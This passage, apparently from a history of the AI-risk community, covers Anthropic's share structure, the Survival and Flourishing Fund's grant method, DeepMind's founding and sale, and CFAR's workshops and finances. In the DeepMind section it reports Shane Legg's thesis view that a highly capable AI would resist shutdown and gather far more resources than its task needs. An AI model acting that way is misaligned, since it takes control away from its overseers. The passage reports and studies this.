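| Kind of share | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
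| Class F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board |

The trust is a group of people with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it is meant to help the company balance profit against the public good. Shareholders vote only on the remaining directors, and in those votes the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. If Tallinn holds 1 per cent of the company in Class A shares, he casts roughly half of 1 per cent of the votes, or slightly more because Class N shares usually carry no votes.

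The founders designed these arrangements to stop investors from pushing Anthropic to put profit first. They work just as well against an investor who wants the company to slow down. Tallinn may still get a hearing because the founders know him and he helped them early, but that depends on their goodwill. The information he gets as an owner is also worth less than it was, since a listed company has to publish its accounts and main risks.

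Two criticisms noted by the BBC don't fit Tallinn very well. Some critics dismiss the AI industry's calls for regulation as a way for the largest companies to protect their lead, and others see dire predictions about AI as advertising. A halt to training would probably lower the price of Tallinn's Anthropic shares, because investors are paying for future models. But it could also keep the leading companies ahead, and under his proposal they could continue selling their existing models. He could therefore gain or lose financially from a halt, though he had been warning about extinction for a decade before Anthropic existed.

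The clearest benefit of the investment so far is money he can give away. Until the 2026 sale, most of the fortune was in private company shares, which are hard to sell.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides money

Since 2019 Tallinn has done much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to which he is the main contributor. In the early 2010s he mostly chose groups himself, often after meeting the people who ran them. The fund lets him hand much of that work to others without leaving the decision to a committee vote. It uses a method called the "S-process", in which the S stands for simulation.

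In each round, groups apply to the fund, which picks a panel of "recommenders" to read the applications and judge how much good each further dollar would do at each group. The first $50,000 might pay for a researcher the project needs to survive, while the next $50,000 might only pay for a nicer office. Recommenders therefore assign lower values to later dollars instead of giving each group a single score. The panel meets to discuss the applications, and members can change their values afterwards. Meanwhile, the funder decides how much to trust each recommender, which determines how much money that person's judgements will direct.

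A program then hands out the money in small steps until it runs out. At each step, it uses one recommender's numbers and the total each group has received so far from all recommenders to give the next slice to the group where that recommender thinks it would do the most good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the results come from "numerical inputs" by both funders and recommenders.

Here is an invented example, much simpler than a real round. A funder has $100,000 for two applicants, a research group and a summer school. The two recommenders are Ana and Ben. They give these values, in points per dollar:

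| Recommender and applicant | First $40,000 | Any further money |
|---|---|---|
| Ana on the research group | 10 | 2 |
| Ana on the summer school | 6 | 6 |
| Ben on the research group | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the summer school | 6 | 6 |

The funder trusts them equally, so each directs $50,000, and they take turns in steps of $10,000. Ana's first four steps go to the research group, which she rates at 10 points per dollar, compared with 6 for the summer school. The group then has its $40,000, and Ana thinks more would be worth only 2 points per dollar, so her fifth step goes to the school. All five of Ben's steps go to the school. The research group ends up with $40,000 and the school with $60,000.

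If the funder had averaged the two sets of values, the research group would have scored 5 and the school 6, and the school would have received all the money. The S-process is therefore more likely than averaging to fund a project that one person loves and another thinks worthless. That is sensible for a funder who thinks the most valuable projects often look odd to most people, as the Singularity Institute did in 2009, but it also lets one mistaken enthusiast get a bad project funded.

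The result depends heavily on how much the funder trusts each recommender. If the funder let Ana direct only $20,000 and Ben $80,000, the research group would get $20,000. In this simple version, a recommender gains nothing by exaggerating. If Ana multiplied all her values by ten, her money would go to the same places, because the program only compares her values with one another. She could gain by understating the value of a group that she and Ben both like, since Ben would then fund it and she could spend her share on something else. Open discussion among the recommenders makes this trick harder to hide, but it also lets a persuasive recommender sway the others.

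For groups that can't wait for a full round, the fund also makes faster payments called speculation grants, which can count towards any money a later round recommends for the same group. In 2025 the fund added matching pledges, at rates such as two to one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. These pledges raise the same doubt as Thiel's match in 2006.

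### Where the money goes, and who decides

In 2025 the fund allocated $34.33 million, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. About $29 million went to work on AI and $2.5 million to protection against biological threats. The remaining $2.8 million or so went to other causes, including fertility, longevity, forecasting, mathematics and effective altruist groups. At that rate, the fund gives away as much in two and a half weeks as MIRI credits Tallinn with donating to it over seventeen years.

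The fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, or possibly more. The main round accounted for $14 million to $28 million of this. Its largest track had six recommenders and was expected to give $10 million to $20 million, according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Two smaller tracks dealt with freedom and fairness. The fund also added three rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and what it called human self-enhancement and empowerment. Applications closed in April, with results due in September.

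These sums are large for the nonprofits that receive them but small beside Tallinn's new wealth. The 2025 total, including other funders' money, is about 0.2 per cent of the November 2026 estimate of $17 billion. If he sells even a modest part of his Anthropic shares and donates the proceeds, the fund or a similar one could become many times larger, and how it chooses groups will matter more.

That choice depends on people who often know one another. Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped run MetaMed while Tallinn was its chairman, was a recommender in a 2021 round that gave out $9.6 million. Tallinn had good reason to trust someone he had worked with, and recommenders from the applicants' community understand their work. But these recommenders may also have shared a house with an applicant or worked for one, or may hope to work for one later.

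Funders usually handle such conflicts of interest by asking the judge either to disclose the connection or to stay out of the decision. Staying out has an unusually large downside in the S-process. If Ana sat on the research group's board and stepped aside, the group would get nothing, because she was its only supporter. If she only disclosed the connection, the group could still get its $40,000, but the funder would have to work out how much of her enthusiasm came from loyalty rather than knowledge.

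A larger panel reduces the problem, since five recommenders remain when one of six steps aside. The 2026 rules also helped a little, because every application with guaranteed eligibility went to all three tracks of the main round. Neither measure does much for a good applicant whom nobody on the panels has heard of. That applicant has to persuade at least one recommender through the written application, while a friend of the panel may have been explaining their project to the recommenders for years.

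## The founding of DeepMind

Personal introductions also helped DeepMind get its first large investment. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to start a company in London to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. Few investors took the idea seriously. The founders reached Thiel through Yudkowsky, and Thiel's venture capital firm became their first major backer.

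### Three founders

Hassabis was a chess master at thirteen and lead programmer on the best-selling computer game *Theme Park* at seventeen. He later founded a games studio that promised to simulate a whole country with about a million individual citizens. After five years it released a game set in one city, and the studio closed in 2005. According to tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of the same name, his engineers had learned not to tell him what they couldn't do. Hassabis then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he found that patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus also could not imagine new experiences. He concluded that a general AI would need to simulate possible futures as well as recognise patterns.

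Legg, a New Zealander, had written his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Switzerland. It centred on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed, and weights each one by length, halving the weight for every extra bit. It then picks the actions that lead to the most reward on average across these weighted programs. The calculation would take infinite computing power, so nobody can build AIXI, but it gives a precise standard for an ideal general intelligence.

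According to tianpan.co's summary of the thesis, Legg also expected a machine closer to that standard to resist being switched off, because it could not then reach its goal, and to gather far more resources than its task required. It could do both without malice. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his "number one risk for this century". At various times he put the chance of a catastrophe anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent.

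Hassabis and Legg met at University College London in 2009. Suleyman, whose best friend was Hassabis's younger brother, had no technical training. He had co-founded a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London.

### How they reached Thiel

Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, an essay about Mallaby's biography on the blog Millicosm. In *Ego, fear and money*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. They describe Hassabis meeting Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, which had a chessboard in the living room. Hassabis, once the world's second-best chess player under fourteen, told the reporters he had prepared for the meeting for a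 year and planned to use chess as his "unique hook".

If Hassabis had been preparing for a year, he had probably chosen Thiel as a potential investor before he met Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's introduction could still have helped, since Thiel had been supporting Yudkowsky's institute for almost five years and had reason to listen to him. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky also recommended the company, or how strongly.

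Hassabis recalled at Stanford, in a conversation reported by McDowell (2026), that the business plan had two steps: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." The plan named no product, and he said the investors who heard it were "quite confused".

Thiel and his firm, Founders Fund, nevertheless agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), more than all the Thiel Foundation's recorded gifts to the Singularity Institute combined. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because so few others wanted it. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund. Nosek argued for the deal when most people thought AI was a dead end, and Thiel encouraged his partners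 to back unlikely ideas. The founders therefore needed a supporter inside the firm as well as the introduction that got them a hearing.

Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He also advised the founders. He did not take part in the first round, and has corrected the common claim that he was, like Thiel, one of the original backers. At the price Google later paid, that stake would have been worth roughly $6.5 million. As later at Anthropic, any influence he had depended on the founders' willingness to listen, and at least Legg already shared his main fear.

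### Why the founders sold

DeepMind found another investor through Thiel's network. About two years after the first deal, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference organised by Founders Fund, which had also invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

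DeepMind was meanwhile training a program to play old Atari video games such as *Space Invaders*. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, saw a demonstration and wanted to buy the company. *Book review* adds that Musk may have prompted Google's interest by boasting to Page about his investment. The demonstration and the boast could both have contributed.

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But by late 2012 Thiel would not invest more, because he found the company too expensive and AI too mainstream. Hassabis also disliked spending time raising money. Large companies had also started to compete for researchers. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two students showed that a neural network could recognise objects in pictures with surprising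 accuracy, and then auctioned their services. DeepMind dropped out of the bidding early. Google won with a bid of $44 million for the three of them, nearly twenty times what Thiel's side had invested in DeepMind two years before.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put the price at more than $500 million, while Metz and colleagues later gave it as $650 million. Facebook had offered the founders more money personally, but Metz and colleagues report that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not accept the founders' safety conditions. According to *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk tried to buy the company too, but Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough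 computing power.

### What became of the safety conditions

The founders insisted on two conditions. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI it developed.

The second condition could give the board very little power or a great deal. If Google chose the board's members and could ignore their decisions, the board could only advise. If the board could halt a project and Google could not dismiss its members, Google would have given up control over the most valuable thing it was buying. A board also needs to know what the researchers are doing to judge when to object.

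Outsiders could not find out which kind of board Google had agreed to. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies who the members were and what they discussed. It received its only on-the-record answer in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the ethics board was "progressing very well" and described it as internal. Confidentiality may have let members speak freely about unreleased research, but it also prevented outsiders from checking whether the board was independent or had changed anything.

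The board held its first meeting on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Page attended. DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for more legal autonomy within Google. According to Fudzilla, Hassabis told staff in 2021 that these talks had failed and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders had asked for a board independent of the people who run the business.

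The military condition fared no better. Google has since agreed to let the American Department of War use its AI models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former researcher Alex Turner writes that he spent months asking senior people to defend DeepMind's commitment against such weapons, and that nearly all of them declined. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a LessWrong commentary on Turner's resignation, calls the episode "a cautionary tale", because Hassabis had sold the company on condition that nothing like this would happen. It is unclear whether the 2014 terms still legally bind Google. Even if they do, the founders may be the only people who could enforce them, and those who stayed work for Google.

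The founders of DeepMind were in an unusually strong position to demand safeguards. Two of the world's richest companies wanted to buy the company, and the founders turned down a larger personal payout. But once Google owned DeepMind, they had little leverage except the threat to leave.

### Musk and the founding of OpenAI

Musk made money on the sale but was unhappy to lose his connection with DeepMind. In July 2015, at his birthday party in the Napa Valley, he argued with Page about whether AI would destroy humanity. Page looked forward to a future in which people merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed. When Musk objected, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours humans over digital beings.

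A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who then ran a programme for start-ups, and several AI researchers. Metz and colleagues trace OpenAI, which opened late that year, to this dinner. They attribute Musk's decision to his disagreement with Page and his anger at losing DeepMind.

In a passage quoted in *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended the August board meeting, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then used what they heard "to double-cross" Hassabis. The meeting was meant to make DeepMind safer, but both men soon backed a second laboratory, OpenAI. It is hard to know how much the meeting mattered, because the dinner with Altman took place around the same time and Musk may already have been planning a competitor.

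The second laboratory also undid Hassabis's plan for safety. He had hoped that the best researchers would work in a single team, sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project, so that they would not have to race anyone. Hassabis and Musk both responded to their fear of what AI could do in the wrong hands by building it, but Musk did not trust Google to run that team.

### Did the community help start the race?

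Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, partly by helping DeepMind get money when few people took the subject seriously. Members of the community have argued similarly, and some recall Yudkowsky saying that his own efforts had made the situation worse. The basic facts support part of this. Yudkowsky made the introduction, Thiel's firm supplied the first large sum, and the firm's conference put Hassabis in touch with Musk, who later helped found OpenAI.

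Without the introduction, DeepMind would probably still have existed, but after a delay of some months to two years. The founders had few alternatives in 2010, since most investors saw no future in AI and those who heard the pitch were confused. A year or two later they would have had many more. By the end of 2012 Thiel himself considered the field too fashionable, and Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were bidding tens of millions of dollars for Hinton's group. Hassabis was also very persistent, and might have found a smaller sum elsewhere or another way to reach Thiel.

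A delay at DeepMind would have delayed the field by less. Hinton's group made its breakthrough at a university, and Yudkowsky and the Summits had no role in the bidding that followed. Google would have had a strong AI team without DeepMind. The introduction probably affected who led the race, and how the leaders thought about it, more than whether there was a race.

DeepMind's influence on OpenAI is harder to dismiss. Musk appears to have learned of the danger from superintelligence, or at least begun to take it seriously, over lunch with Hassabis. His quarrel with Google about DeepMind then helped push him to found OpenAI as a competitor. Without DeepMind he would have lacked that reason to start a laboratory, though he might have found another. OpenAI's later release of ChatGPT greatly intensified the competition, and Anthropic, which Tallinn backed, grew out of OpenAI. At each step, people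 who feared AI put money or talent into building it, usually because they trusted themselves more than whoever was ahead.

Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. *Book review* disputes this, noting that rival countries have limited nuclear weapons by treaty and that Musk and Altman seem to have started competing for reasons unconnected with China. The objection is fair when applied to the timing and bitterness of the race. But if AGI is as useful as its builders believe, other companies would have pursued it eventually, whatever happened at Musk's party.

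*The Framers and the Framed*, a Scholar's Stage response to an earlier *New York Times* article, argues that rationalists have far less influence in Silicon Valley than the newspaper suggested. That may well be true of the technology industry as a whole, but the DeepMind introduction required influence with only one investor, at a time when very few others were interested.

Some in the community defend the outcome, arguing that without DeepMind and OpenAI, AGI would have come from a bank or a large technology company whose leaders had never thought about the danger. Legg's later role leading DeepMind's safety research supports this defence. Google's ownership weakens it, because the founders ended up inside such a company and could not keep the board they had asked for.

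Yudkowsky has been kinder about DeepMind's founders than his general pessimism might suggest. He has written that Hassabis understands the problem better than many people do, though the two don't quite agree about it. He has also written that he thinks even more highly of Legg but doubts that Legg is in charge. A former MIRI researcher recalled MIRI's leaders telling her that DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if given good reasons to. Yudkowsky replied that he did not remember saying this and that it did not sound like him.

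The founders don't accept that their position was contradictory. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the goal was never to eliminate or pause the technology but "to mitigate the downsides." In November 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Hassabis told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". Five months after ChatGPT's release, he told Mallaby, "This is wartime." He has since proposed a standards body within the American government to oversee every company that builds the most advanced models. Unlike the private agreement of 2014, such a body could bind Google's competitors as well as Google.

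## The Center for Applied Rationality

The Singularity Institute was trying to teach people to think clearly about AI. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon volunteered to take this on in 2011, and her efforts led to CFAR.

### From minicamp to nonprofit

The first minicamp, advertised as offering "Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk", ran from 28 May to 4 June 2011. A longer Rationality Boot Camp ran from mid-June into August. In July, the group incorporated a separate nonprofit called the Feynman Foundation. They seem to have used that name only on paper, since they usually called the project "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org". They announced the name Center for Applied Rationality in May 2012 and changed the legal name on 10 July, between the second and third minicamps of that year.

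CFAR's *Official Records* gives 2012 as the founding year, a year after the corporation was formed. CFAR's mission page, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Center for Applied Rationality*, lists four founders: Salamon, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Valentine Smith, who appears in the tax filings as Michael Smith. Yudkowsky is not listed, although Salamon has said she took on the work at his suggestion. The new nonprofit spent $3,219 in 2012, far too little for three camps, so the Singularity Institute presumably still paid for most of them.

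In August 2012 CFAR also held the first Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a free camp in Berkeley on mathematics and rationality for high-school students. It lasted eight days, and some later camps lasted nearly two weeks. SPARC ran every summer until at least 2019. A European version started under CFAR and became a separate organisation in 2019. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million for the two programmes and related activities, a third of everything it gave CFAR.

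### Who came, and what they paid

A standard workshop lasted four and a half days. About 25 participants arrived on a Wednesday evening, stayed in a large house with the staff, usually in shared rooms, and left Sunday night or Monday morning. They spent the days in small classes and paired exercises, and most evenings in conversation. Salamon's *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) explains that the staff deliberately made it easy to form friendships, for example by giving people flashcards of one another's names and faces. Many participants told her they had made friends there for the first time since college, a decade or more earlier.

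CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop from 2012 to 2020, according to Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), and offered refunds to people who later decided it hadn't been worth it. The full price was more than a tenth of the median annual income in the 2012 LessWrong survey. Tallinn funded a scholarship that sent selected Estonian students to workshops. CFAR also taught classes for the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to skip or leave university and pursue their own projects.

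CFAR ran seven workshops in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017. By July 2017 it had 909 alumni. Salamon puts total attendance at its longer programmes at about 1,900, counting some people more than once. The journalist Jennifer Kahn, writing in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2016, found the techniques useful for changing her own habits but disliked the groupthink, jargon and lack of privacy.

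The techniques are simple enough to explain in a book, and CFAR has published a free handbook, though mainly as reference material for people who had already attended a workshop (CFAR, 2021). In *Retrospective on Teaching Rationality Workshops*, an alumnus who later taught some of the same material to students argues that people learn it through practice, and that a class gets them to practise when they otherwise might not.

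### Three techniques

In a class recorded as EA Global's *CFAR Workshop* (2018), a CFAR instructor divided rationality into forming true beliefs and taking effective action, much as Yudkowsky had in 2009. CFAR took some of its techniques, such as trigger-action planning, from academic psychology and invented others, such as goal factoring and double crux.

**Goal factoring** is a way to choose between actions, or to replace them, by asking what they are for. The handbook's chapter *Goal Factoring* starts with a tired person deciding whether to go to a friend's party or stay at home with leftovers and a film. Someone using goal factoring lists what each evening would provide and anything unpleasant about it, then looks for a plan that provides more of what they want, whereas most people would weigh the two evenings against each other.

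A short LessWrong definition, also titled *Goal Factoring*, gives the example of someone who goes to the gym and browses Facebook. She first writes down the goals behind each activity, which are exercise and contact with other people. Then she lists the drawbacks; perhaps the gym is dull and Facebook leaves her feeling worse. Next, she looks for other ways to meet both goals and thinks of playing tennis with a friend. Finally, she imagines giving up the gym and notices whether she feels reluctant. If she does, she may have missed a goal that tennis won't help much with, such as getting stronger.

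Sometimes the exercise shows that a habit no longer has a purpose. *Training Regime Day 7*, a lesson in a LessWrong series, describes its author's habit of checking websites about Magic: The Gathering after losing interest in the game. The exercise can also confirm that an action is worth keeping. The lesson gives the example of brushing teeth, because its author could think of few better ways to keep them.

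**Trigger-action planning** links something a person wants to do to a specific event that will remind them to do it. Suppose Omar keeps forgetting to phone his mother. Resolving to phone more often doesn't specify a time, so he picks something he already does at a suitable time and plans, "When I put my plate in the dishwasher after Sunday lunch, I ring my mother." He rehearses this several times in his head, imagining the plate in his hand and then reaching for the phone. After a month he notices that he forgot on Sundays when he ate out, so he adds a second trigger, paying the bill.

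Psychologists call trigger-action plans implementation intentions. The handbook's chapter *Trigger-Action Planning* cites an analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants. On average, people who made these plans did 0.65 standard deviations better than comparison groups, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 74th percentile. This is much better evidence than CFAR has for goal factoring, for which the handbook calls the support "anecdotally strong".

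**Double crux** is a technique for two people who disagree and want to find out who is right. A crux is a belief that would change a person's mind about the original question if it turned out to be wrong. The two people look for a crux they share and investigate it instead of repeating their arguments.

Suppose Ruth thinks her elderly father should stop driving, and her sister Maya thinks he should continue. Each asks herself what would change her mind. Ruth is worried about his reactions, and would drop her objection if he proved to be a safe driver. Maya's first reason is that he would be lonely without the car. But when she imagines a neighbour offering him lifts, she still wants him to drive, so loneliness isn't her crux. She realises that she thinks he is safe, and would want him to stop if he weren't. Both sisters' views therefore depend on whether he drives safely, and they can ask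 an instructor to assess him.

The method works less well when someone's opinion rests on five moderate reasons, none decisive alone. It also can't settle a difference in values with more facts. If Maya thought her father had a right to drive even if he was dangerous, the assessment wouldn't help.

### Where the money came from

CFAR depended much more on donors than on customers. ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality* gives these figures from its tax filings:

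| Year | Donations and grants | Programme fees | Total income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $346,064 | $214,544 | $560,681 | $644,478 |
| 2014 | $857,842 | $84,147 | $942,162 | $817,941 |
| 2015 | $661,491 | $243,914 | $905,671 | $920,414 |
| 2016 | $1,724,513 | $252,193 | $1,979,112 | $1,311,803 |
| 2017 | $1,792,753 | $306,313 | $2,106,184 | $1,800,171 |
| 2018 | $3,718,665 | $140,171 | $3,858,875 | $2,329,592 |
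| 2019 | $1,396,587 | $162,738 | $1,566,753 | $2,171,434 |

Fees supplied only 12 per cent of CFAR's income over these seven years. Fee income was oddly low in 2014, when CFAR ran nine workshops but took in about $9,350 in fees per workshop, less than the full price of three places. Either it gave very large discounts or it recorded some fees as donations.

CFAR's finances were precarious at first. It ended 2013 with net assets of $3,727, and Salamon, Galef and Smith each earned $42,000 a year until 2015. Large grants then made it more secure. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute recommended a $111,757 grant for a workshop for promising AI students. Open Philanthropy gave about $3.6 million between 2016 and 2020, just over a third of all donations to CFAR in those years.

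Tallinn's share is harder to work out. CFAR lists him among its recent donors without giving an amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from him, had given CFAR over $1.6 million by June 2022, but some of that may have been for the team that runs LessWrong, which was legally part of CFAR by then.

According to *What's going on at CFAR?*, most donations to CFAR between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI. They gave because CFAR found recruits for MIRI, or because they thought CFAR would reduce the risk in some other way. Many effective altruists were also more willing to pay full price for a workshop because they thought it would help them do more good. CFAR therefore had a strong financial reason to attract people who might work on AI, even when its workshops covered general subjects.

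### Did the workshops work?

In 2012 CFAR ran a randomised trial with about fifty people to measure its results. Those who attended a workshop became less neurotic and more confident that they could solve problems, according to surveys of the participants and people close to them. A trial this small can easily miss a real effect or exaggerate one that it finds. CFAR was slow to publish the results, and a staff member later admitted that it should have shared them earlier. The staff had also interviewed people before the workshop to score how well they reasoned about intellectual topics, but they dropped this measure because the scores were unreliable.

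A later, larger study, *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015), surveyed participants about a week before their workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 (69 per cent) completed the second. Keys, a CFAR researcher, decided against a control group because CFAR would have had to recruit people who wanted to attend a workshop and then make them wait a year.

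The study gave effect sizes in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the original group to about the 62nd percentile.

| Measure | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Planning and completing projects effectively | 0.45 |
| Finding emotions helpful rather than a hindrance | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 |
| Finding useful new techniques | 0.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
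| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Overall life satisfaction | 0.17 |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 |
| One reasoning puzzle | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | -0.10 (not significant) |

Thirteen of the 24 measures showed statistically significant improvement, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result. Something probably changed, at least in how people answered the questions.

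Keys found no clear improvement in reasoning. In the puzzle in the table, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, though most people say they can't tell because they don't know whether Anne is married. If she is, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34 per cent of participants answered correctly, compared with 43 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three other tests of bias couldn't show an improvement, because participants showed no clear bias even before the workshop.

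The main weakness is that the results rely on people's descriptions of themselves. Someone who has just learned that planning for obstacles is a good habit may be more inclined to say they have it. Keys therefore placed less trust in the results on planning and emotions, which are the two largest in the table. Surveys of people's friends would help, and CFAR was still collecting these when Keys wrote.

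People who gained nothing may also have been less likely to reply. If the missing 31 per cent didn't change at all, the true effects would be about two thirds of the size reported. Keys checked this by following up with participants from the two most recent workshops until 88 per cent had replied. These participants had improved by about the same amount as the whole sample, so missing replies probably had only a small effect on the results.

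Without a control group, it is also hard to know how participants would have fared had they not attended. People may sign up for a workshop when their lives feel stuck, and many of them would feel better a year later anyway. Keys found that those who answered after a longer gap had improved no more than those who answered sooner, which suggests steady personal growth was not the cause. But a recovery that took only a few months would produce the same pattern. Keys also asked the CFAR staff whether people usually arrived at a high or low point in their lives. On average they said slightly high, but this was only their impression.

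A randomised control group would deal with both problems, since its members would also grow and recover. It wouldn't stop people who had paid $3,900 from wanting to believe the money was well spent. It also couldn't separate the effect of the techniques from that of the new friends or the five days away from home, though someone deciding whether to attend may not care which of these helps. The evidence makes it plausible that a workshop left people a little happier and better organised, but gives almost no support to the idea that they reasoned better, which CFAR needed to show if it wanted to improve thinking about AI.

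### AI safety as the stated purpose

Until 2016 CFAR described itself as cause-neutral, meaning that it taught people to think without telling them which problems to work on. On 3 December 2016, Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would concentrate on improving the thinking of people who might reduce the risk from AI. She wanted "a simple clear mission", and compared the change to the Singularity Institute's reorganisation under Luke Muehlhauser. She also hoped to attract people interested in making good thinking work even on a subject as confusing as AI safety.

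Supporters thought the two kinds of work would help each other, because researchers would get better at a difficult problem and CFAR would have a serious test of its methods. The change also made CFAR more open about what many of its staff and donors already cared about. Salamon insisted she didn't want to use rationality as a recruiting slogan. She disliked a summary of the new mission on the discussion site Arbital, and in comments preserved by Zolayvar (2016) she suggested "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" instead.

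Several readers on LessWrong objected, and at least two said they would stop donating. One argued that neutrality protected the methods, because staff who officially believed that AI was the most important cause, and who worked and socialized with people who agreed, would be tempted to teach only the kinds of reasoning that led to that conclusion. Another feared that newcomers would feel pressure to accept the community's view instead of reaching their own. Some critics worried more about reputation, because they found it embarrassing to be associated with AI safety.

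One suggestion was to create a separate organisation for AI work, as GiveWell had done with Open Philanthropy, and leave CFAR to teach everyone else. A reply in CFAR's defence was that anyone who wanted a cause-neutral group could start one, and CFAR would probably help. But a new group would have lacked CFAR's teachers, alumni and donors, and most of those donors were paying for work on AI.

In the following years CFAR moved towards AI. In 2018 it began running workshops with MIRI for computer scientists that combined rationality classes with discussions of AI risk. By the end of the decade, ordinary workshops and alumni events took up only about 30 per cent of the staff's workshop time.

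Salamon later conceded that much of what the critics had feared was true. In *Comment reply*, an essay on why CFAR had not got further, she wrote that the staff often judged a class by whether students liked it or seemed changed, and too rarely by whether it helped them solve problems in the outside world. AI safety gave the staff little useful feedback, because nobody could quickly tell whether a technique had made AI safer, but they could see at once whether it made people want to work on AI.

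Salamon's main example was internal double crux, in which a person holds a conversation between two conflicting parts of their own mind. She led many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk was real. She had meant it to help them think, but it became prominent in the AI workshops largely because it so often persuaded them. She now suspects that many people used it to talk themselves out of justified doubts. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burned out while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily returned to the work, and about a year later he burned out again.

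This doesn't prove that the 2016 decision caused the problem, since Salamon and CFAR's donors had cared about AI from the beginning. But changing the mission removed one reason to resist the pressure.

### The pause and the FTX money

CFAR's finances had weakened before the pandemic. In 2018 it disbanded a volunteer panel of alumni that had badly handled allegations of sexual harassment and manipulation against a member of the community. It then cancelled that year's fundraiser. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it a $375,000 exit grant, a last payment meant to give an organisation time to find other support. Rice describes the grant as about a year of operating support, but at CFAR's 2019 rate of spending it would have lasted about two months.

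Covid-19 then made residential workshops impossible. In June 2020 the staff announced that they were on sabbatical, which one of them described in *How is it going with CFAR?* as time for "reading, and learning and scheming". They later offered individual coaching but held no mainline workshops for over two years.

During the pause, CFAR's income rose from $2.3 million in 2020 to $11.6 million in 2022, mostly because the LessWrong team, now called Lightcone Infrastructure, was legally part of it. Programmes brought in only $27,480 in 2022. Lucido Data's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists income of $6.3 million and assets of $23 million for 2024. The recent filings are therefore a poor guide to the workshops.

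Some of the 2022 money came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded. Court documents list payments to CFAR between March and October 2022, and FTX went bankrupt weeks later. In May 2024 the managers of the bankrupt company sued CFAR, Lightcone and two other organisations to recover money for its creditors (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). According to a news report copied by Longterm Wiki, they sought $5 million that they said had helped to buy a former hotel in Berkeley.

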